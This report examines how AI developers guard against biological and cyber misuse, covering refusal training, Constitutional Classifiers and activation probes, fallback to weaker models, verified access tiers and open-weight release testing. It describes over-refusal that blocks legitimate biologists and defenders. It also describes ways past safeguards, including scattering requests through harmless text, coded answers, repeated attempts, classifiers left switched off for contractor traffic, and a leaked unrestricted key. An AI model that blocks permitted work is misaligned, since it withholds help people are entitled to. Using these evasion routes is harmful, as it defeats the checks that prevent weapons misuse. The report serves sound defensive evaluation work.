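Unlearning works best alongside other safeguards on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Attackers can't retrain the weights directly, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers can extract less of the hazardous knowledge. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could restore that knowledge, but the developer can run unlearning again before deploying the customer's version.

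### Released weights and commercial use

Unlearning is weak as the only protection for a model with downloadable weights, because an attacker can keep retraining a private copy that the developer cannot repair. Li and colleagues say that their method does not address this threat. RepSelect may make an attack harder, but a developer would need to test it against far more than 282 sentences before relying on it. Shkabrii and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with careful data selection and access control.

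The experiments described here used openly available or purpose-built models, so they provide no direct evidence about unlearning in a leading commercial system. In their review of earlier work, Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as developers that filter pretraining data, but for unlearning they cite only research papers, several of which show how to reverse it.

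## Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training and classifiers leave hazardous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep people from using it. Developers often combine them. OpenAI, for example, layers trained refusals, classifiers and later checks for misuse.

### How refusal training sets a boundary

In refusal training, a model learns a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples paired with suitable responses, then applies that boundary to new requests. If almost every biology example in the training set is dangerous, the model may learn to refuse biology requests in general. A developer can make the boundary more precise by adding similar requests that fall on opposite sides of it, such as a question about why a virus spreads easily and a request for help making it spread more easily.

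Models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 32 models that found a strong correlation between the two. It also cites a study in which training models to reason about requests in a structured way reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe.

A model that reasons before it replies can also consider more than the wording of a request. xAI, the developer of Grok, observed Grok 4.6 comparing the files it had been given with the user's stated purpose, often finding discrepancies and then refusing. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was the only model it tested that refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, whichever harness the model used. LatchBio attributes this result more to the model's intelligence than to any classifier.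 However, a model could meet that standard and still fail to refuse nearly half of the hazardous tasks.

Refusals can also vary between attempts. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one answer. To stop this, the developer needs a system outside the model that detects repeated attempts.

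Jailbreaks work against refusal training because the same model interprets the request, decides whether to refuse, and holds the knowledge needed to answer. If a classifier is added, an attacker also has to get the same message past a second system.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method Anthropic uses to train its classifiers. The developer writes a constitution, a set of plain-language rules defining harmful and permitted content, and uses it to generate large numbers of artificial examples. The classifier learns from these examples and from a large pool of harmless text, which helps prevent false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

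The first system used two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's message, and the output classifier read the model's reply as the model produced it and could stop a dangerous reply partway through. The classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and the system refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computation and the refusals limited the system's practical use.

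Further testing at Anthropic exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language, which an output classifier failed to flag because it checked the answer without the question.

Such tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore receive worse help than the baseline suggests. But the difference between the two attacks suggests a better one might preserve more of the model's ability.

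### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the user's message. This makes coded language easier to recognise, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

To reduce the cost, the team tried a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Because the first stage doesn't block anything, the developer can make it very sensitive without inconveniencing many users. In this version, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

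The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the main model's activations. For each token, the probe calculates:

Probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

- a is the list of activations for that token, taken from every layer of the model.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe learns both in training.
- σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

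A running average of the scores keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. A harmful conversation may also begin harmlessly, but its training label, "harmful", applies to all of it. To keep the probe from learning to flag harmless openings, the researchers gave the most weight in training to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful.

The probe takes little extra computation because it reuses activations the main model has already calculated. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

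In the final system, which Anthropic tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifiers work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to block requests based on the probe alone.

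The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
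| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a later implementation of the original design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%.

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for the final system's robustness therefore rests partly on the fact that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak that produced sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

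Such tests may underestimate skilled attackers. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK government's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing arrangements.

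Developers use similar detectors in cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the activations for every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes on anything it flags. OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

### Fallback in Claude Fable

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for biology.

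Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the range because it worried about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic's most capable models outperformed specialised protein models without training for the task. The company concluded that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

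Falling back to a weaker model reduces the hazard only if that model has a lower baseline. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability, which concerns known weapons, but not CB-2 capability, which concerns new ones. It reached the same formal conclusion about Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. But Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

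Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5 therefore mainly withholds the extra ability that might help an expert create a new weapon. It does much less to limit help with known weapons, so Opus 5 needs its own classifier.

One example comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, as described by Business Standard. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu's adaptation to mammals and spread through the air. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using the more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones, mostly for data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models gave only limited uplift. That estimate supports falling back to weaker models, but they still helped with worrying research for several weeks.

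### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

In late 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations that had the same weights but different safeguards. One had the biology classifiers switched off, which left the model's own refusals as the only safeguard. A "railfree" version had neither refusals nor classifiers for biology. Others had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter.

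SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before the public release. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request with their classifiers off, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task. This is less dangerous than helping with the original sequence, but SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

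SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated version refused every request when the classifiers were off.

| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Initial version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% |

The production versions refused everything throughout the assessment because the classifiers blocked the requests. An evaluator who tested only those versions would have seen a perfect score both before and after the update. That score would have been correct for an ordinary user making an ordinary request, but it would not have shown that the classifiers provided almost all of the protection.

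If a jailbreak had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for an approved user, the model would have helped with nearly every request in the test. A developer therefore needs to test the model's refusals with the classifiers off, and to repeat the test for each new version, since an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

The update is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the problem SecureBio had found. It is weaker evidence that the model improved on other hazardous tasks, because a developer can improve a model's behaviour on a known test without improving it everywhere. Testing the updated model on similar requests that OpenAI had never seen would help to show whether the improvement was broader.

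### BioTIER's design and results

SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts. A general-purpose model should refuse 398 of them: 249 on the most dangerous subjects and 149 on research suitable for verified scientists. It should answer the other 144, many of which were written to fall close to the boundary. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model can't do well just by refusing those with alarming words.

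Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. If the developer's filter blocked a prompt, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer. Because BioTIER doesn't measure whether answers are correct, a model could fail the refusal test by giving useless information.

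Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among models with downloadable weights, GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The benign prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with hazardous ones. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as requests for practical instructions.

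A single subject, which the researchers did not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered instead of refusing. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject. An overall refusal rate can therefore hide an almost complete failure on one topic.

The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026, and three refused a considerably different share of hazardous prompts than before.

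| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

The share of benign prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. The filter Google added to Gemini therefore made it considerably safer on this test without blocking many more harmless questions. This improvement is easier to achieve from 45.5% than from 95%, because a developer with weak safeguards can start by blocking the most obviously dangerous requests.

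Strict safeguards on one model also do little to stop people from using another. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five other permissive models raised the total only to 388. In one misuse case that Business Standard describes, a platform automatically sent requests that Claude rejected to less restrictive models. How much this matters depends on the other models' baselines, since a permissive model with little knowledge is less useful to an attacker.

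### The cost to legitimate users

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that classifiers triggered a fallback to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average includes programmers and other people who never mention biology. A biologist would have been interrupted much more often, because most biology requests went to the weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate for their narrower classifier, but this is also an average over all traffic, so it doesn't show how often the system stops a virologist.

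Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology at first. It estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The earlier release benefited users in every other field, but the blocking mostly hurt people with harmless biology questions. Constantin's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that false alarms stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

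In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to permit more harmless uses, asked experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for most professional biology unless a researcher could get an exemption as a verified user.

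Blocks fell further with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

The number of blocks alone can't show whether a classifier has become more accurate, because a classifier that misses more hazards also blocks less. BioTIER can help because it measures both missed hazards and false alarms. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. SecureBio found that the share of benign prompts Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. This is good independent evidence that Anthropic can reduce false alarms without letting many more dangerous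 requests through. However, Opus 5.5 still blocked more than two-fifths of the benign prompts, far more than any model in the original BioTIER study.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. In an invented example, 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
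|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about one in 106, are real. A developer who banned every flagged user would ban more than a hundred innocent users for each malicious one. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless sessions, it would produce about 500 false alerts, and roughly one alert in six would be real.

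An alert that triggers a closer examination barely affects the user, and sending a question to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing to answer. The developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms from a system with a second check or a fallback than from one that blocks users immediately.

### Traffic that bypasses the classifier

A classifier, however accurate, can only stop requests that it is run on. AI companies pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the replies, then use the results in training. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of this contractor traffic. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million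 exchanges.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use that stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off the record-keeping that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of those companies' checks could not have stopped even a person with the modest skills described in CB-1. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

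Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model, and the remaining 62 came from elsewhere. These figures are fairly reassuring, although Sonnet 5 may have missed people who disguised what they were doing. A review months later also can't undo any help the models gave.

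While the classifiers were off, the remaining protections were the models' own refusals and the contractors' hiring checks. An assessment of the public product would not have revealed the problem, just as tests of the production version did not reveal the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra. Red-teaming hours and false-alarm rates also describe only the traffic that a classifier examines. To find such gaps, a developer can compare the number of exchanges a model handles with the number its classifiers examine, and send harmless test messages through every route to the model.

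Thezvi thinks Anthropic was right to worry most about similar mistakes it hasn't discovered. If someone claimed to have defeated the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that the person had bypassed them without a jailbreak. The Risk Report also describes how a few contractors found a flaw that let them obtain a key to Claude Mythos Preview and use the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the records and judged the risk low.

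### Research with two plausible purposes

A classifier may also examine a dangerous request and allow it. In two of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, people asked for help with grant applications for research on viruses. The first application proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, and the classifier blocked the request. The second concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity, but it presented the work as a way to weaken a virus, and the classifier allowed it. Opus 5 then prepared the whole application, including the experimental design, in about an hour.

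The second project may have been legitimate, since scientists weaken viruses to make vaccines. But the knowledge needed to reduce a dangerous trait can also help someone preserve or strengthen it. Better training examples might help a classifier recognise some of these cases. Other cases depend on who the user is and what they intend to do, which the request may not show.

### Baselines that justify refusals alone

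Refusal training can be enough when a thorough baseline assessment finds that a model has little hazardous ability. The model might score near chance on WMDP, or far below individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, even after evaluators try hard to improve its performance. Someone who jailbreaks such a model gains little, so the developer has less reason to accept a classifier's cost and false alarms.

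The developer should still test the refusals, repeating each request and trying different wordings. A high refusal rate can't make up for an unreliable baseline, because a single successful jailbreak could expose abilities that the assessment missed.

Developers already seem to scale safeguards to a model's capabilities. In BioTIER, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of hazardous prompts, while several larger Claude models refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's decision to put stronger protections on its most capable models. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on earlier Opus models.

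A smaller model can reasonably have lighter safeguards if its own baseline hazard score is low, but size alone is a poor guide. A new small model may contain as much knowledge as an older large one, so it needs its own assessment, and the developer should reconsider the safeguards if the score rises.

### Baselines that call for classifiers too

A developer should add classifiers when the model could give substantial help to someone who defeats its refusals. Strong evidence of this would include scores well above those of experts on practical troubleshooting, success at hazardous multi-step tasks, or clear uplift in a trial with people. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, far outscored individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer can't safely rely on refusal training for a model that capable if it refuses only 2.1% of requests on a hazardous task, and even a much higher rate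 would leave the model exposed to jailbreaks.

The kind of ability also affects how broad the classifier should be. If the main concern is that novices could make known weapons, a narrow classifier like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested can cover the fairly small set of relevant materials and methods while interrupting very few users. If the developer can't rule out that the model would significantly help experts design new weapons, the classifier has to cover much more research that looks ordinary. This can hinder biologists considerably, as it did with Fable 5.

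A broad classifier does more harm when a model scores high on benign biology, because each false alarm withholds a useful answer. When useful and hazardous knowledge are too entangled for filtering or unlearning to separate, a classifier can still allow beneficial uses and block harmful ones, although the orthopoxvirus case shows how hard it can be to tell them apart.

Fallback is a good compromise when a weaker model can answer most benign questions but does much worse on the hazardous tests. The developer should check this by giving both models the same baseline assessment. If they score similarly on the hazardous tests, the developer should use outright refusals instead.

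## Restricting access to the model or its weights

The same request can be reasonable from a vaccine laboratory and alarming from a stranger. Access restrictions let a developer take account of who is asking. They also determine which other safeguards the developer can enforce.

### From withholding a model to releasing its weights

| Restriction | Who can use the model | What the developer can still enforce |
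|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Its own staff and contractors | Every safeguard, plus security around the weights |
| Limited release | A few chosen organisations | Every safeguard, with close attention to each user |
| Verified access tiers | Approved users, under looser rules than the public | Every safeguard, set separately for each tier |
| General access through a service | Anyone with an account | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans, but with little knowledge of who users are |
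| Released weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing on a private copy; filtering, unlearning and refusal training last only until someone undoes them |

Developers can widen or narrow access to a model as they learn more about it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic gave a strictly limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026. Anthropic followed it in June with Claude Fable 5 for the general public.

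The last row brings the largest change. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* lists three advantages of keeping a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use, add guardrails, and stop users from retraining it. Monitoring let Anthropic ban and report accounts it had caught misusing Claude for worrying biology, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their launch and later restored it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights.

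### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Claude Mythos 5.1, will look for vulnerabilities in software, but it passes requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system) to an Opus model. It also passes on requests for professional research in the life sciences.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes that users can apply to if they need more access. The Cyber Verification Program began by giving defenders certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All the other safeguards stay in place, so passing the biology checks doesn't get a virologist help with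 hacking.

Anthropic kept these restrictions even though its tests placed Mythos 5.1 below the next risk tier in its safety policy. The tests included a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic applied the same biology safeguards to both.

The announcement refers to "vetted" users but gives no detailed eligibility criteria, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the vetting is. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes the life sciences programme as invitation-only. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners.

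### GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI has published more about its conditions for GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology version of GPT-6 Astra. Infobae, drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), reports that each organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, sound governance and control over who uses it. Organisations outside government also go through company verification and compliance checks. Government bodies have a separate route that covers only approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

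OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how organisations apply for access. Someone with authority to represent the organisation applies, verifies the organisation and explains the intended research. After OpenAI reviews the application, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. The organisation must then decide which staff can use the model. In large corporate accounts, the new model is off by default during an initial two-week preview for administrators.

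Customers also have continuing duties. They may use the model only for internal work by authorised personnel, and may not share credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders. A qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or another important decision.

OpenAI has several tiers for biology, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the next.

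| Tier | Models | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Legitimate biology by vetted organisations |
| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with its own safeguards | Everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 | Frontier biological research |

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Discovery users have the older model. It is sensible for a developer to offer less to customers it knows less about and watch them more closely, and to give customers more freedom once they have passed a further review.

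GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses requests to make biological weapons, even from OpenAI's approved Research customers. On the Gryphon test, it refused far less often than GPT-6 Astra but roughly five times as often as the less capable model these customers had before, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, whose refusal rate was 1.8%.

### What verification can miss

Identity checks can confirm that a person works for a real laboratory and has a plausible reason to study viruses, but not what that person intends now or will intend a year later. The request for help with orthopoxviruses that passed Anthropic's classifier could have come from someone with impeccable credentials, which would have made the request look safer.

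Developers also rely heavily on what customers declare about themselves. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* has applicants confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. Customers promise to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can demand more documents or end access at any time, but the 24-hour promise only helps if the customer notices the problem.

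A customer may also give the wrong people access by accident. OpenAI warns administrators that turning off a permission in one role doesn't override another role that grants it, so an employee could keep access that an administrator thought they had removed. Anthropic had a similar lapse when a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

Privacy arrangements can make it harder for the developer to find misuse. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores business customers' data on cloud infrastructure the customers control and, by default, leaves any human review to them. This protects trade secrets, and automated detection continues. But if an employee misuses the model, the employer has to investigate its own staff and may have reasons not to do so thoroughly.

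How much these gaps matter depends on the attacker. In its strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026) distinguishes lone individuals from well-funded groups and state programmes. A developer may stop a lone individual by cutting off information and materials. But a state can make its request through a real research institute and its scientists, and no check on identity or affiliation would expose it. RAND therefore wants companies and governments to share warning signs, because actions that look harmless to each company may form a clear pattern when combined. No system for sharing warning signs exists on the scale RAND proposes.

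Restrictions may also become less effective as other models improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could use published papers and open-source software to approximate a restricted biological tool, or help a user restore abilities that the tool's developer had removed. A developer that restricts a tool should therefore check whether an agent can build a usable version without access to the original.

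### Who is left out

Strict verification favours large institutions in a few countries. GPT-Rosalind has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, as OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) announced, but they need an Enterprise or Business agreement. OpenAI's separate plan for academic laboratories is open only to those at US universities. Approval covers a particular laboratory or workspace, not everyone with a university email address. An independent researcher, or a small public-health laboratory in a poor country, may have a good reason to use the model but no practical way to apply.

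Researchers without approval have to work with safeguards designed for users who haven't been vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that these safeguards create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, scientists in any field could apply to the company for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus-class models.

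The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where a delay of even a few hours can be harmful. CBS News reports that OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Advance verification might have prevented this, but organisations can't always predict that they will need it.

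Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, points to human genome data as a precedent for managed access, since researchers can apply to use sensitive genetic records that aren't public. This suggests that science can function under managed access, though a language model is harder to manage because it can help with far more kinds of work than a database can.

### Testing what an attacker could make of released weights

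The developer of a hosted model can compare the model's knowledge with how well its safeguards hold. Once the weights are released, safeguards offer little protection, because someone with a private copy can retrain the model, connect it to other tools and try again as often as they like. The relevant baseline for released weights is therefore what the model can do after a capable person has tampered with it.

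Before 2025, developers usually estimated the danger of an open-weight release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it while OpenAI was preparing to release it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

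The team first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and also trained it on specialist questions. Early tests showed it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

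They compared the result with two kinds of model:

- **Open-weight models.** These were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and they showed what an attacker could already download.
- **A helpful-only version of o3.** OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The researchers used this version as an upper limit on what someone might extract from a hosted model with jailbreaks.

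On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. On four SecureBio tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. In cybersecurity, the retrained model was also below o3.

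OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study was a much better guide to the danger than a refusal rate. However, the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models might also have improved with retraining, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could eventually become, since attackers can apply later training methods and better tools to the same weights.

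### Open-weight models in 2026

RAND has since tested several newer open-weight models. Guerra says that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. RAND's finding concerns stopping an already capable model from refusing, whereas Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI asked how much further an expensive attack could raise a model's capabilities.

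Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to tamper with a model to misuse it. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its cybersecurity test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in ability.

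Few developers seem to follow OpenAI's example when they decide whether to release weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers of biological models have cited filtered training data as a reason for releasing weights, though further training may undo that protection.

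A bad test result doesn't necessarily delay a release. On 23 July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards failed to block offensive cyber operations. Moonshot planned to publish the weights four days later (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*), and the release went ahead (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). Better refusals would have done little to prevent misuse of the downloadable version, so the release decision should have rested mainly on evidence of how much the model could do without them.

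Governments could require such tests, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the voluntary US review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. As a result, the releases that developers can't reverse get the least outside scrutiny.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what already exists. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one gives very little protection and also withholds its benefits. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open-weight models make advanced AI more accessible and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. The Hugging Face investigation is a good example of open-weight models helping defenders.

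The argument is sound when the comparison is fair. The existing model has to be one that people can download, since the developer of a hosted model can ban an attacker or fix a jailbreak. Evaluators should also tamper with both models to the same extent. Even if the two models score equally, the new one may be more dangerous if it runs on an ordinary laptop and the existing one needs a rack of specialised chips, because many more people could use it.

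Using the argument repeatedly creates a further problem, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any open-weight release that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing one on a test of hazardous biology. The best open model scores 40%, and the next five models each score 4 points higher than the last. Every release passes, yet the best open model now scores 60%, and nobody has had to decide whether a 20-point increase is acceptable. The five models may come from five companies, each of which can correctly say that it raised the top score by only 4 points.

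Blocking the fifth release would prevent only the last 4 percentage points, because the fourth model, at 56%, is already public. This makes the objection hard to act on one release at a time. But the fifth release also makes a sixth, at 64%, easier to justify.

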